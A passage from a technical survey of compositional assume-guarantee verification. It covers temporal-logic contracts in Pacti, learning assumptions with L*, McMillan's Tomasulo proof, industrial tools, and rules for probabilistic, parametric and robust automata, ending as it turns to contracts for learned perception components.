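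The 2023 version handled only linear inequalities, which cannot express "always" or "eventually". It also did not check whether a component implements its contract. Somebody has to prove that separately, for example with a model checker, and for a learned component this can be the hardest part.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to properties over time. GR(1) is a fragment of temporal logic in which a specification consists of conditions that hold at the start of a run, at every step, or infinitely often. It covers many practical requirements on controllers, including some liveness properties.

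Their main example is an emergency braking system with a safety supervisor, a vehicle and a component that predicts the distance left to an obstacle. The supervisor's contract includes a hazard signal for obstacles within 15 metres. When there is no hazard, the supervisor commands a speed of at least a tenth of the distance, so at 16 metres it may command 1.6 m/s. But the vehicle's contract assumes a command of at least 2 m/s whenever the car is meant to be moving. Composing the contracts exposed this mismatch by producing a new assumption, found in neither contract, that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away when there is no hazard signal.

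Narter and colleagues also computed the quotient, which gives the requirements for any supervisor that could work with this vehicle. One requirement is that the commanded speed in metres per second may not exceed the distance in metres minus 1.5. Computing the three-part composition and the quotient took a median of 0.93 seconds.

The running time depends mostly on how many internal variables the tool has to eliminate. In one set of tests with Boolean variables, a single elimination step took 0.06 seconds for two variables, 27 seconds for six, and more than ten minutes for eight. Eliminating eight real-valued variables took less than a second. Extra liveness conditions added little to the tool's running time, whereas an exact method based on automata took 62 seconds with five of them and more than 300 with six. The exact method was much faster when there were many variables to eliminate,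 taking 7.8 seconds for seven variables compared with the tool's 137.

The tool is fast partly because it approximates. An exact result may not be expressible in GR(1), so the tool returns a conservative one. In 16,000 checks on random problems, Narter and colleagues found no unsound result. On the non-trivial problems, the answer was exact 79% of the time when the tool weakened a guarantee, but only 35% when it strengthened a condition, as it does to compute a composed assumption. An engineer may therefore get an assumption that is stricter than necessary and reject an environment in which the system would have worked.

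Neither version of Pacti can compose two components that take each other's outputs as inputs if the assumptions depend on those signals. The sensor and the controller form such a loop, so Pacti would reject their contracts until an engineer restated them by hand.

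## Has compositional verification paid off for ordinary software and hardware?

Compositional verification has produced proofs about some large designs, including a processor with far too many states to check as a whole. In most cases, people decided how to split the system and wrote down what each part could assume. Attempts to automate those two steps have been much less successful. For a long time nobody could measure how much work the method saves, because every experiment needed handwritten assumptions.

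### Learning an assumption

In 2003 Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu showed how to generate assumptions automatically. They used L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown finite automaton from two kinds of question. A membership query tests whether the automaton accepts a given sequence of events. A conjecture is a complete candidate automaton, and the answer is either "correct" or a sequence on which the candidate is wrong.

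Suppose M2 has to keep a property G, with M1 as its environment. The automaton to learn is the weakest assumption under which M2 keeps G, and a model checker answers the questions. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the loop:

1. For each membership query, the model checker runs M2 against that single trace. The trace belongs in the assumption if G cannot fail.
2. When the answers are enough to define an automaton, L* proposes it as a candidate A.
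3. The model checker tests ⟨A⟩ M2 ⟨G⟩. If this fails, A is too weak, and L* uses the counterexample to build a new candidate.
4. If it succeeds, the model checker tests whether M1 satisfies A. If so, the asymmetric rule proves that the system satisfies G.
5. If M1 has a trace that A forbids, the model checker runs M2 against that trace. Either G fails, which means the system has a real bug, or A was too strong and L* has to weaken it.

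In the communication channel from earlier, Input repeats "input, send, ack", Output repeats "send, output, ack", and inputs and outputs should alternate. The assumption about Output can mention send, output and ack. L* starts with the shortest traces. A single send is harmless. So is a single ack, because Input doesn't take part in an ack until it has sent something. But a single output could come before any input, so the assumption excludes it.

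The first candidate assumption therefore permits any sequence of sends and acks, but no outputs. Under this assumption, Input can perform *input, send, ack, input*, which has no output between the two inputs. This counterexample shows that an ack must not directly follow a send, and L* makes more queries to find out what may directly follow a send.

The second candidate has two states. The first forbids outputs and moves to the second on a send. The second forbids acks and returns to the first on an output or another send. Returning on another send does no harm because Input never sends twice in a row. Under this assumption, Input keeps the property, and Output satisfies the assumption, so the proof is complete.

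Păsăreanu and colleagues also try a different version of Output, which accepts several sends before it produces an output. It can perform *send, send, output*, which the second candidate forbids. Input causes no violation when run against this trace, so the candidate was too strong. After two more rounds, L* reaches the weakest assumption, and both checks succeed.

The loop always ends with a proof or a real bug. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures, each larger than the one before. The number of membership queries grows roughly with n² times the number of events in the alphabet, and each query is a small model-checking run, so the method can save work only if a small assumption is enough.

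### All the ways to cut a system in two

Once assumptions could be generated automatically, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2006) could test whether assume-guarantee reasoning is better than monolithic checking. They took a set of systems and properties and tried every way of dividing each system into two subsystems (127 ways for a system of eight modules), so that a poor choice of split could not explain a bad result. They used two verifiers: LTSA, which composes state machines, and FLAVERS, which is based on data-flow analysis. They then enlarged the systems by repeating tasks, for example by adding customers to a model of a self-service gas station.

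Cobleigh and his co-authors found only a few cases in which assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a property on a larger system than monolithic checking could, and in those cases the system was only a few sizes larger. They called this result discouraging, though preliminary, and wrote that it raised doubts about the approach's usefulness. The journal version, *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), reports the same finding and still calls it discouraging.

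A system only a few sizes larger can have many more states. If each extra customer multiplies the number of states by ten, a system with three more customers has a thousand times as many. But being able to verify three more customers hardly helps an engineer whose system has fifty. The study was also limited to two-way splits, and a system with many parts might gain more from being split further.

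Păsăreanu and colleagues, including Cobleigh, describe some of the same data more favourably. They write that for most properties of the gas station and of Chiron, a graphical user interface, learning did better than monolithic checking and needed an assumption with only one state. Both accounts may be right, because saving time or memory at one system size does not necessarily make it feasible to check a larger system. For their own experiments, Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose some of the properties on which learning had done badly.

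Their main improvement was to shrink the alphabet. In one example, a server lets two clients take turns using a resource, and the components share eight events: a request, a grant, a denial and a cancellation for each client. Learning over all eight events gives an assumption with eight states. But only the four grant and cancellation events are needed to show that the clients never hold the resource at the same time, and with those events an assumption with three states is enough.

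Alphabet refinement searches for such a subset automatically. It starts with the shared events that appear in the property and adds others as needed. A small alphabet can produce false alarms. For example, if client 2's cancellation is left out of the alphabet, a run in which client 2 returns the resource before client 1 gets it looks like a violation. The algorithm compares the apparent violation with the full trace, finds the cancellation there, and adds it to the alphabet.

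One test used a model of flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers in which several users compete for resources. The test checked whether the rover never drives and communicates at the same time. The table gives running times when the method splits off components one at a time.

| Users | Largest assumption | Learning with alphabet refinement | Monolithic checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 states | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
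| 3 | 8 states | 4.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 10 states | 13.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 12 states | 35.2 s | 27.7 s |
| 6 | 14 states | 91.8 s | out of memory |

Here the advantage of learning should keep growing with the number of users, because from three users on, each additional user multiplies the learning time by less than three and the monolithic checking time by more than ten. Without refinement, learning reached the 30-minute limit whenever there were more than two users.

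This was the best case, however. Of the 16 configurations in that comparison, monolithic checking finished 15 and was faster in all of them, though it often needed more memory. Learning with refinement failed on three, all for one property of Chiron. With five of Chiron's display modules, it ran out of time with an assumption of 76 states. When Păsăreanu and colleagues used a two-way split based on the best one from the 2006 study, checking the same property took 18 seconds and needed a three-state assumption, while monolithic checking took 1.5 seconds.

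Other researchers changed how assumptions are represented. When components communicate through shared Boolean variables, each new variable doubles the alphabet, so ten variables give 1,024 possible events. Nam and Alur's symbolic method handles such alphabets with binary decision diagrams. It also splits the system into components automatically, by partitioning a graph of the variables. *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, by Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, replaced L* with a method that starts from a coarse abstraction of one component and refines it. The resulting assumptions can be nondeterministic, unlike those from L*, and a nondeterministic automaton can be much smaller. But in 2017 *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component* still described learning-based approaches as slow because of the overhead of learning, and said their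 assumptions may become very large.

### A processor that runs instructions out of order

The strongest evidence for compositional verification comes from hardware, where an expert supplied the decomposition. Many processors execute an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. Tomasulo's algorithm, published in 1967, keeps each waiting instruction in a slot called a reservation station. A register holds either a value or a tag naming the station that will produce it. Each result travels with its tag on a shared bus, and every station that needs the result copies it.

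McMillan (1998), in *Verification of an Implementation of Tomasulo's Algorithm by Compositional Model Checking*, proved that an arithmetic unit using Tomasulo's algorithm behaves like a simple machine that executes the instructions in order. The unit had 16 registers of 32 bits and 16 reservation stations. The registers alone hold 512 bits of data, which can take about 10^154 different values.

McMillan added bookkeeping variables that record, for each station, the operands and the result that the simple machine would compute. With these he could say what each part of the design should contain:

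- A register without a tag holds the correct value.
- If a register is waiting for station k, the correct result of k is the value the register should get.
- An operand held in a station is correct, and if the station is waiting for k instead, the correct result of k is the operand it needs.
- A value on the bus with tag k is the correct result of k.

The proofs of these statements rely on each other, because operands are correct if the values on the bus are correct, and vice versa. Induction over time makes this circular reasoning sound, as it did for the copying components. Each proof uses the detailed design of at most two registers or stations, and uses the statements about the others in place of their designs. Only the proof about the bus also needs the arithmetic pipeline.

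McMillan also used the fact that the stations are interchangeable. The statement about one station waiting for another has 8,192 instances, one for every pair of stations and every bit. The tool has to check only two, one for a station paired with itself and one for two different stations. All the checks together took 92 seconds on a 266 MHz Pentium II.

The original design failed the checks because of a real error. The unit mishandled any instruction that arrived just as one of its operands was returning on the bus. McMillan added a bypass for this case, and the 92 seconds are for the corrected design.

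The proof covered a design with no interrupts or mispredicted branches, whose only arithmetic operation was integer addition, and a processor that stalled forever would have met the specification. Later work removed several of these restrictions. In *Verification of Infinite State Systems by Compositional Model Checking*, McMillan extended the method to any word size and any number of registers, stations and execution units. McMillan then proved that an implementation with arbitrary resources also makes progress, using a circular rule that is sound for liveness. In *Microarchitecture Verification by Compositional Model Checking*, Jhala and McMillan applied compositional model checking to a complete processor design with branch prediction, speculative execution and reordered memory operations. They found that each feature added little to the proof effort.

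The computer did the checking, but McMillan wrote that "substantial human insight was required" to find the lemmas. The text of his proof was still much shorter than that of the design.

### Procedures, aircraft and a rover

Facebook's Infer, which the company released as open source in 2015, applies compositional analysis to ordinary code. It analyses one procedure at a time and summarises the memory state the procedure requires and the state it leaves. For example, if a procedure reads the first element of a list, its summary requires that the list pointer is not null. If a caller passes on a list it received, the requirement becomes part of the caller's summary, but if the caller passes a pointer it has just set to null, Infer reports an error.

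The programmers supplied the decomposition when they divided the code into procedures, and Infer works out the assumptions itself. This is easier than learning an assumption with L*, because a summary describes only the memory at the start and end of one call, rather than a long exchange of messages. After a change, Infer reanalyses only the changed procedures and those that depend on their summaries. Dino Distefano and colleagues at Facebook reported in 2019 that Infer took 15 minutes on average to check a change to a codebase of tens of millions of lines. But Infer looks for general faults, such as null pointers, memory leaks and data races, and can miss some, so a clean report does not prove that a program meets its specification.

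In aerospace, engineers tend to write the contracts themselves. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, developed AGREE, a tool for checking contracts in models of a system's architecture. It uses a model checker to prove, layer by layer, that the contracts of the parts imply the contract of the whole. The company used AGREE in a US defence research programme whose test aircraft included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. These proofs cover the architecture but not the components' code.

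Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh, in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, connected verification of the design to verification of the code for the control software of an experimental NASA Mars rover. They modelled the design as small state machines, found a violation of a safety property, and corrected the design. L* then produced an assumption for the corrected design. To reuse the assumption on the Java code, they inserted calls by hand where the code corresponded to events in the design, such as method calls and the locking of objects. The model checker abandoned any run that broke the assumption and reported any remaining run that broke the property. This showed that the code preserved the property. They also suggest using such assumptions after deployment, to monitor an environment that can't be modelled fully and trigger recovery when it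 behaves unexpectedly.

Checking parts separately can also reveal faults that a check of the whole system would miss. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu used assumptions to test a NASA system and found a component that did not match its design. The mismatch did not make the system violate the property being checked, so monolithic model checking would not have detected it. But it could still cause trouble if another team relied on the design when replacing a neighbouring component.

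### Who chooses the parts?

Infer, AGREE and the rover project started from boundaries that engineers had drawn for other reasons. Giannakopoulou and colleagues report that well-designed systems have small interfaces between components, and that the assumptions they generated were much smaller than the components' models. They add that a system's architecture is not always the best decomposition for verification. McMillan's proof is an example. Instead of following the processor's main blocks, he split the register file and the set of stations into single elements and reasoned about them in pairs.

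Even when a system has good boundaries between its parts, someone still has to work out the assumptions each part makes about the others. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) found in *You assume, we guarantee* that assume-guarantee reasoning did not offer "instant solutions" to large verification problems. Success depended critically on building suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified stand-ins for parts of the system. An expert who understands why a design works can often write a good abstraction module, which may be the main reason the hand-guided proofs went so much further than the automatic ones.

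Researchers have kept trying to automate the choice of parts. *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Zhu, He and colleagues, calls this a "vexing problem" and uses data mining to look for a good split. *Recomposition* (2024) breaks a system into small components, regroups them in several ways that look promising, and tries these groupings in parallel. It was competitive with the monolithic checker TLC, but not clearly better.

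*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) addresses protocols that must work for any number of participants, which ordinary model checking cannot cover. Proving such a protocol correct requires an invariant, which can be very complicated because every step of every component must preserve it. Dardik and Kang give each component a contract and look for a local invariant that only that component's steps must preserve, under the contract's assumption. The local invariants together form an invariant for the whole protocol.

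The running example is a database transaction in which a manager commands several participants to commit or abort, and no participant may commit if another aborts. The participants cannot ensure this by themselves because they follow the manager's commands. They need to assume, for instance, that the manager never sends both commands and that it orders a commit only after every participant has reported being ready. The manager can guarantee this from its own state, without any details of how the participants work.

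Dardik and Kang also applied the method to an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB. No existing automatic method could find an invariant for this protocol. They found one, but only semi-automatically.

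## What breaks when components behave probabilistically?

The yes-or-no rules described so far don't work for a network that loses one message in a thousand, because its guarantee has to bound a probability. But once guarantees are probabilistic, a contract can mean several different things, and some familiar arguments about traces are no longer valid.

### Probabilistic automata and their schedulers

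Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch introduced the standard model, the probabilistic automaton, in 1994. It has a set of states, including an initial state, and a set of transitions. Each transition starts in a state, is labeled with an action and leads to a probability distribution over next states. In an MDP, the state and the action determine this distribution, but a probabilistic automaton may have several transitions with the same label from the same state, each with its own distribution.

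As with ordinary automata, two components running in parallel perform shared actions together and all others separately. In a shared step, the probability of each joint next state is the product of each component's probability of moving to its part of that state.

*Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a sensor and a device. When the sensor detects a fault, it sends the device a warning and then a shutdown signal, but with probability 0.2 it skips the warning. The device always powers down correctly if it has received the warning, but otherwise it fails with probability 0.1.

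A scheduler resolves the remaining choices, possibly at random, and may use the whole history of the run to do so. A system satisfies "G with probability at least p" if G holds with at least that probability under every scheduler.

The sensor and the device together have no nondeterministic choices, so the system has only one scheduler, and the device fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The device alone does have a nondeterministic choice, because either the warning or the shutdown signal may come first. Its schedulers represent all the sensors it might be connected to. If the warning comes first with probability y, the device fails with probability 0.1 × (1 − y).

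### Three meanings of a probabilistic contract

If a contract's assumption A and guarantee G are both sets of traces, there are at least three ways to add probabilities:

- **Implication:** the probability that A implies G is at least p.
- **Conditional:** the probability of G given A is at least p.
- **Threshold:** if A has probability at least a, then G has probability at least g.

The implication reading uses the probability of the saturated guarantee, "G or not A". Suppose A holds in only 10% of runs, and G fails in all of them. The other 90% of runs violate A, so the implication contract holds with p = 0.9, even though G never holds when A does. The probability of G given A is 0, so the conditional contract fails for every positive p. A threshold contract with a = 0.5 does not apply, because the probability of A is below 0.5.

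A threshold contract can be satisfied even if its guarantee G never holds in the same run as its assumption A. Suppose A holds in half of all runs, and G holds in exactly the other half. Both have probability 0.5, so they satisfy the contract "if A has probability at least 0.5, so does G".

The three readings also support different conclusions about a whole system. Suppose the environment makes A true with probability at least a. For the device, A is "the warning comes before the shutdown signal" and G is "the device does not fail". A warned device never fails, so the first two contracts hold with p = 1, and the sensor provides a = 0.8.

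| Reading | What follows about the probability of G | For the device |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | at least a + p − 1 | at least 0.8 |
| Conditional | at least a × p | at least 0.8 |
| Threshold | at least g | at least 0.98 |

The first two contracts give a weak result because they contain no information about unwarned devices, most of which also power down correctly. The threshold contract, which Kwiatkowska and her co-authors use, covers all runs, warned and unwarned. They mention that Kumar and Vasudevan used conditional probabilities to verify hardware, but for fully random models without schedulers.

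### A guess that is always right

Ordinary trace inclusion means that every trace of one component is also a trace of another. When it holds, replacing the second component with the first adds no new traces to the larger system. The probabilistic version compares trace distributions, which are the probabilities with which an automaton produces each sequence of actions under a given scheduler. One automaton is included in another if the second can produce every trace distribution that the first can. Segala pointed out in 1995 that this inclusion can fail once both automata run in parallel with the same third component.

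A guessing game shows why. Two kinds of guesser each perform "start" and then guess "heads" or "tails". The late guesser has a single start transition, to a state where it can make either guess. The early guesser has two start transitions, one to a state where it can only guess heads and the other to a state where it can only guess tails.

On their own, the two guessers have the same trace distributions, because each can guess heads with any probability q and tails otherwise. They differ only in whether the scheduler chooses during the start or after it.

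Now we add a coin that also takes part in "start". It lands heads or tails with probability 0.5 each and reveals the result only after the guess. With the early guesser, the scheduler must choose the guess as the coin is tossed, so the guess is right half the time. With the late guesser, the scheduler chooses after the coin has landed, and its choice may depend on the whole joint state, including the coin's hidden result, so it can make the guess right in every run. The early guesser cannot produce that trace distribution, so inclusion fails.

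No real guesser could do this, because it has no information about how the coin landed. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of Lynch's work, traces the difficulty with composition to mixing random choices with choices left open.

A stricter relation called simulation does distinguish the two guessers, because it compares automata state by state and only the late guesser has a state from which both guesses are possible. Parallel composition preserves simulation, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that it often distinguishes too much to be very useful in practice.

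A bound that holds under every scheduler also holds under the realistic ones, so including unrealistic schedulers does not make a proof wrong. However, it can cause false alarms. For example, the claim "the guess is right at most half the time" is true of any guesser that could exist, but a model checker that considers every scheduler will reject it.

### Why not forbid the unrealistic schedulers?

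*Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) describes distributed schedulers, which rule out such cases. Each component makes its own choices, using only the information about other components that they have already sent it. Under a distributed scheduler, the late guesser is right exactly half the time.

When several components are ready, the choice of which moves first might also leak information. *Distributed Synthesis in Continuous Time* (2016) studies a class of models in which components wait for random lengths of time. It proves that if each component's choices depend only on its own history, the order of simultaneous actions cannot change the probability of reaching a goal.

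Restricting schedulers to local information makes the general verification problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. This is true even of the basic question of how likely the system is to reach a given set of states. Mertens and colleagues cite this result for a model by Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti (2014), in which components interleave their steps under distributed schedulers.

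Two finite components are enough to make verification undecidable. Suppose the first receives no information, and each of its actions moves the second to a random next state. A deterministic scheduler for the first component is then a fixed sequence of actions. Deciding whether some sequence takes the second component to its goal with probability above one half is equivalent to a question about finite automata with random transitions that Azaria Paz showed to be undecidable in 1971.

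The result holds only if some component must choose without full information and the number of steps is unlimited. If every choice may depend on the full joint state, a computer can find the maximum probability in time polynomial in the number of joint states. If the number of steps is fixed, each component has finitely many local histories, so a program could in principle try every combination of deterministic schedulers, though this is rarely practical. For a run of ten steps, a component that makes one of two observations after each step and has two actions to choose from has 2^1023 deterministic schedulers.

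### Checking a contract by linear programming

Kwiatkowska and her co-authors keep schedulers that have full information and accept the resulting false alarms. In 2010 they published the first fully automated compositional method for probabilistic automata, and the 2013 paper extends it, but users still have to supply the assumptions.

Their triple is a threshold contract for a component M. It holds if every scheduler of M that gives A probability at least a also gives G probability at least g. A program checks this by searching for a counterexample, a scheduler that gives A probability at least a but G probability less than g. This is called multi-objective model checking because the scheduler has to meet several conditions at once.

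The search reduces to a linear program, which optimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. Each variable is the expected number of times a run takes a particular transition. For every state the run passes through, expected departures must equal expected arrivals, counting the start of the run as one arrival at the initial state. The probability of reaching an error state is a sum of these variables, so the assumption and the guarantee both become linear conditions. Solving the program takes time polynomial in the size of the component and of the automata that describe A and G.

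For the device, the program needs only two variables. Let y be the probability that the warning comes first and z be the probability that the shutdown signal comes first, so y + z = 1. The assumption is y ≥ 0.8, so the failure probability, 0.1z, is at most 0.02, which it reaches when z = 0.2.

A separate check on the sensor shows that it warns first with probability 0.8. Combining the two results with the probabilistic version of the asymmetric rule gives a system failure probability of at most 0.02. In this case the bound is exact.

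The same calculation shows how reliable the sensor must be. If it warns first with probability at least a, the device avoids failure with probability at least 0.9 + 0.1a. A designer who needs only 0.97 can therefore use a cheaper sensor that warns first 70% of the time.

### Why the rule survives the coin

The proof of the rule takes an arbitrary scheduler for the whole system and derives one for each component, called a projection. After a given local history, the projection gives each of the component's transitions its average probability over everything the rest of the system may have done. Any event that involves only the component's own actions has the same probability under the projection as in the whole system.

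In the coin game, the projection onto the late guesser has the guesser choosing heads half the time, but loses the connection between the guess and the coin. This does not matter for a contract about how often the guesser says heads, but a contract about correct guesses has to be stated over both components' actions.

A projection may also stop partway through, because the scheduler for the whole system may never give the component another turn. This should be harmless for safety properties, but the rules for liveness properties and expected costs require fairness, meaning that, with probability 1, every component keeps taking steps.

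Mertens and colleagues found that the 2013 paper mishandles stopping in one case because it defines safety properties as sets of infinite traces. Suppose a property concerns only actions a and c, and the system performs b forever. Keeping only the actions relevant to the property leaves an empty trace, which is not infinite, so it counts as a violation even though nothing bad has happened. As a result, the asymmetric rule can prove something false. Mertens and colleagues fix this by including finite traces in the definition.

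The 2013 paper also includes a rule labeled circular. In this rule, M2 satisfies one property without any assumption, M1 satisfies a second property assuming the first, and M2 satisfies G assuming the second. Because the first step assumes nothing, the rule does not need the induction over time that justified circular reasoning about the copying components. However, it cannot replace that induction when neither component can guarantee anything on its own.

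Rules for expected totals are simpler, because expectations add up even when the components depend on each other. In another example from the paper, a machine has to complete two jobs. It can do each job slowly in 3 seconds, or quickly in 1-second attempts that each have a 10% chance of failing and needing a retry, which takes 10/9 seconds on average in total. Doing a job slowly instead of quickly adds 17/9 seconds to the expected time. If the controller orders at most half a slow job on average, the expected total is at most 20/9 + 17/18 = 19/6 seconds, or about 3.2. This bound holds however the controller decides when to order slow jobs.

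### How much did it save?

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method in PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. Their main case study was Aspnes and Herlihy's consensus algorithm, in which networked processes try to agree on a value over several rounds. Each round uses a shared coin protocol, with a parameter K that controls how long it tends to run. The table gives some of their results for the highest probability that the processes fail to decide in time.

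| Processes | Rounds | K | Joint states | Whole system | Compositional | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5,158 | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 0.108 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 671,894 | 472.5 s | 5.9 s | 0.000002 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 million | 3,589 s | 23.5 s | 0.229 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 million | over 6 hours | 66.9 s | 0.025 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 150 million | 20,372 s | 200.1 s | 0.052 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 2 billion | out of memory | 243.4 s | 0.0006 |

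Whenever both methods finished, they gave the same probability. The compositional bounds on the expected number of steps were less accurate. The worst bound was 260 steps, while the true maximum was 212.

The second case study was Zeroconf, a protocol that new devices use to choose an address on a local network. With eight test messages, the compositional method took 32 seconds to bound the probability of choosing an address already in use, while checking the whole system took 142 seconds. But the compositional bound was 0.000009, more than 9,000 times the true value. For questions about whether and when the protocol finishes, checking the whole system was faster and gave exact answers.

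The consensus results are much better than what Cobleigh and his co-authors found for ordinary programs, where assume-guarantee reasoning seldom made it possible to verify larger systems. But there were only two case studies, and people who understood the models wrote the assumptions by hand. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker had already adapted the L* algorithm in 2010 to learn assumptions expressed as probabilistic safety properties, but the case studies did not use their method.

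It was also unclear in 2013 whether the rules were complete. Completeness is usually proved by taking a full description of one component as the assumption, but here assumptions are bounds on probabilities and expected costs, which may not be able to describe a component fully. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke avoided this problem in 2012 by using probabilistic automata as assumptions and comparing them by simulation. Their rule is complete because a component can serve as its own assumption.

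### What happens without independence

The consensus proof also relied on the coin protocols of different rounds being independent, which allows their failure probabilities to be multiplied. For two processes and K = 2, the probability of failure is 0.108333 after three rounds. Each further round multiplies it by the same number, giving 0.011736 after four rounds and 0.001271 after five.

Without independence, bounds can weaken quickly. Suppose two components each keep their guarantee with probability 0.9. If their failures never occur in the same run, one of them fails in 20% of runs, so both guarantees hold with probability 0.8. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.81.

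The difference is small for two components but grows as more are added. Suppose 100 components each meet their guarantee with probability 0.99. The probability that all 100 guarantees hold in the same run is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, if failures are independent, and 0.99 if they always happen together. It could also be 0, because every run could contain exactly one failure, so the separate guarantees don't ensure that all 100 ever hold at once.

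Independence matters much less when failures are rare enough. For 100 components at 0.9999, the bound is 0.99 without assuming independence and about 0.99005 with it. An engineer who can't show that failures are independent can ask for more reliable components instead, although higher reliability is harder to demonstrate.

The random outcomes of separate probabilistic automata are independent, but a scheduler can link their choices, as it does in the coin game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a rule that uses independence when two components have no actions in common, including the actions in their assumptions. If the first component keeps its guarantee with probability at least p1 and the second with probability at least p2, then at least one guarantee holds with probability at least p1 + p2 − p1p2. When p1 and p2 are both 0.5, this lower bound is 0.75.

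This works if each component meets its bound under every scheduler, as in the consensus study. The published rule also allows assumptions, and with them the probability it guarantees appears to be too high. Suppose two components can each succeed or fail, and for each one the assumption and the guarantee are both that it succeeds with probability at least 0.5. Both triples are then trivially true. A scheduler can make both components succeed or both fail, with equal probability. Both assumptions hold, but the probability that at least one component succeeds is 0.5 rather than 0.75.

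### When the probabilities are uncertain

All of these calculations use exact probabilities, which engineers rarely know. Suppose tests indicate that the sensor skips the warning with a probability between 0.15 and 0.25, and that an unwarned device fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The worst case is a failure probability of 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. Combining the worst case for each part works here, but it does not always work. Mertens and colleagues studied when it does in a 2025 conference paper and an extended version in March 2026.

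Parametric and robust automata represent uncertainty in different ways. A parametric automaton has formulas such as p or 1 − p in place of numerical probabilities, and each parameter has one value throughout the system. A robust automaton has a set of permitted distributions for each transition, and an imaginary player called nature picks one each time the system takes that transition.

Mertens and colleagues extend the asymmetric and circular rules to parametric automata, along with the rules for expected costs and for components without shared actions. The extension works because fixing the parameters gives an ordinary probabilistic automaton, to which the old rules apply. If one check succeeds for one range of parameter values and the other check for another range, the conclusion holds wherever the ranges overlap. The range proven this way can be slightly narrower than the true one. In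 one of their examples, the rule proves a property for values of p up to 0.1, but the property holds up to 1/9.

Another rule covers monotonicity. If raising a parameter never lowers an event's probability in either component, under any scheduler, then raising it never lowers that probability in the whole system. The probability is then lowest at the bottom of the parameter's range, so only that value needs checking. The rule requires that no transition probability changes between zero and a positive number within the range.

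The asymmetric and circular safety rules hold for robust automata if nature's choice may depend on the whole history of the run and every set of distributions is convex, meaning it contains all the weighted averages of its members. Choosing at random between two permitted distributions then has the same effect as choosing their weighted average, which is also permitted. Nature's choices can therefore be merged with the scheduler's, which turns the model into an ordinary probabilistic automaton, possibly with infinitely many transitions. Parallel composition can produce sets that are not convex, so Mertens and colleagues add the missing averages. This enlarges the sets, so a proof for the enlarged system also covers the original.

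If either condition fails, the asymmetric rule can prove something false. To see why convexity matters, suppose a worker component has two permitted distributions. Under the first, it crashes with probability 0.5. Under the second, it always requests an override and crashes if it gets one. A controller tosses a coin and grants overrides only on heads, so an override happens with probability at most 0.5. Assuming that bound, the worker alone crashes with probability at most 0.5 under either distribution.

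In the combined system, nature can pick a distribution after the coin has landed. If overrides are available, it picks the second, and the worker always crashes. If not, it picks the first, and the worker crashes half the time, so the overall probability of a crash is 0.75. If the worker's set had been convex, it would have included an even mixture of the two distributions. The check on the worker alone would then have found this probability, and the rule would not have applied.

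The rule also fails if nature is memoryless, meaning that it must pick the same distribution whenever the system is in the same state. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, something bad happens if a component goes left on its first visit to a state and right on its second. Nature chooses the probability q of going left, which must be between 0.1 and 0.9. When the component runs alone, nature must use the same q both times, so the bad event has probability q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. In the combined system, the other component changes state between the two visits, so the visits occur in different joint states. Nature can then make left 90% likely the first time and right 90% likely the second, which raises the probability of the bad event to 0.81.

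A third failure comes from using interval arithmetic, a common shortcut, to compute the combined system. It calculates separate lower and upper bounds on the probability of each joint next state and then permits any distribution within those bounds, which loses the connections between the probabilities. In Mertens and colleagues' example, a component reaches a particular state with probability at most 0.9. The combined intervals allow one joint state that includes it to have probability 0.9 and another to have 0.05, for a total of 0.95, so the component's guarantee is false in the combined model.

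These distinctions matter when probabilities are estimated from data. An estimate usually concerns one fixed but unknown number, such as how often a sensor skips its warning, and the interval around it is convex. Memoryless nature is the wrong model for such a number, even though the number does not change over time. The rule fails because memoryless nature can still use different values for the same sensor when other components are in different states.

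An engineer can avoid this by making the unknown number a parameter, which keeps its value the same everywhere, but parametric automata are computationally much harder to check than ordinary ones. The alternative is to let nature's choices depend on the history. This covers every fixed value as a special case, but it can be very pessimistic, giving 0.81 in the left-right example, where no fixed value gives more than 0.25. In either case, the proof depends on the intervals containing the true values, and an interval estimated from a finite sample may not.

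Mertens and colleagues have not implemented their rules. They write that an implementation would need efficient multi-objective algorithms for parametric and robust MDPs.

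## How do you write a contract for a component that was learned?

Under the speed sensor's contract, if the speed never exceeds 30 m/s, the error never exceeds 1 m/s. The carmaker can name and measure both quantities. If a neural network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images, its contract's assumption should describe the images on which the network is reliable. "Daylight" and "a clean lens" are conditions on the world, and nobody knows how to turn them into conditions on pixel values. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of an emergency braking system whose camera produces images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, there are 256^1,800,000 possible images.

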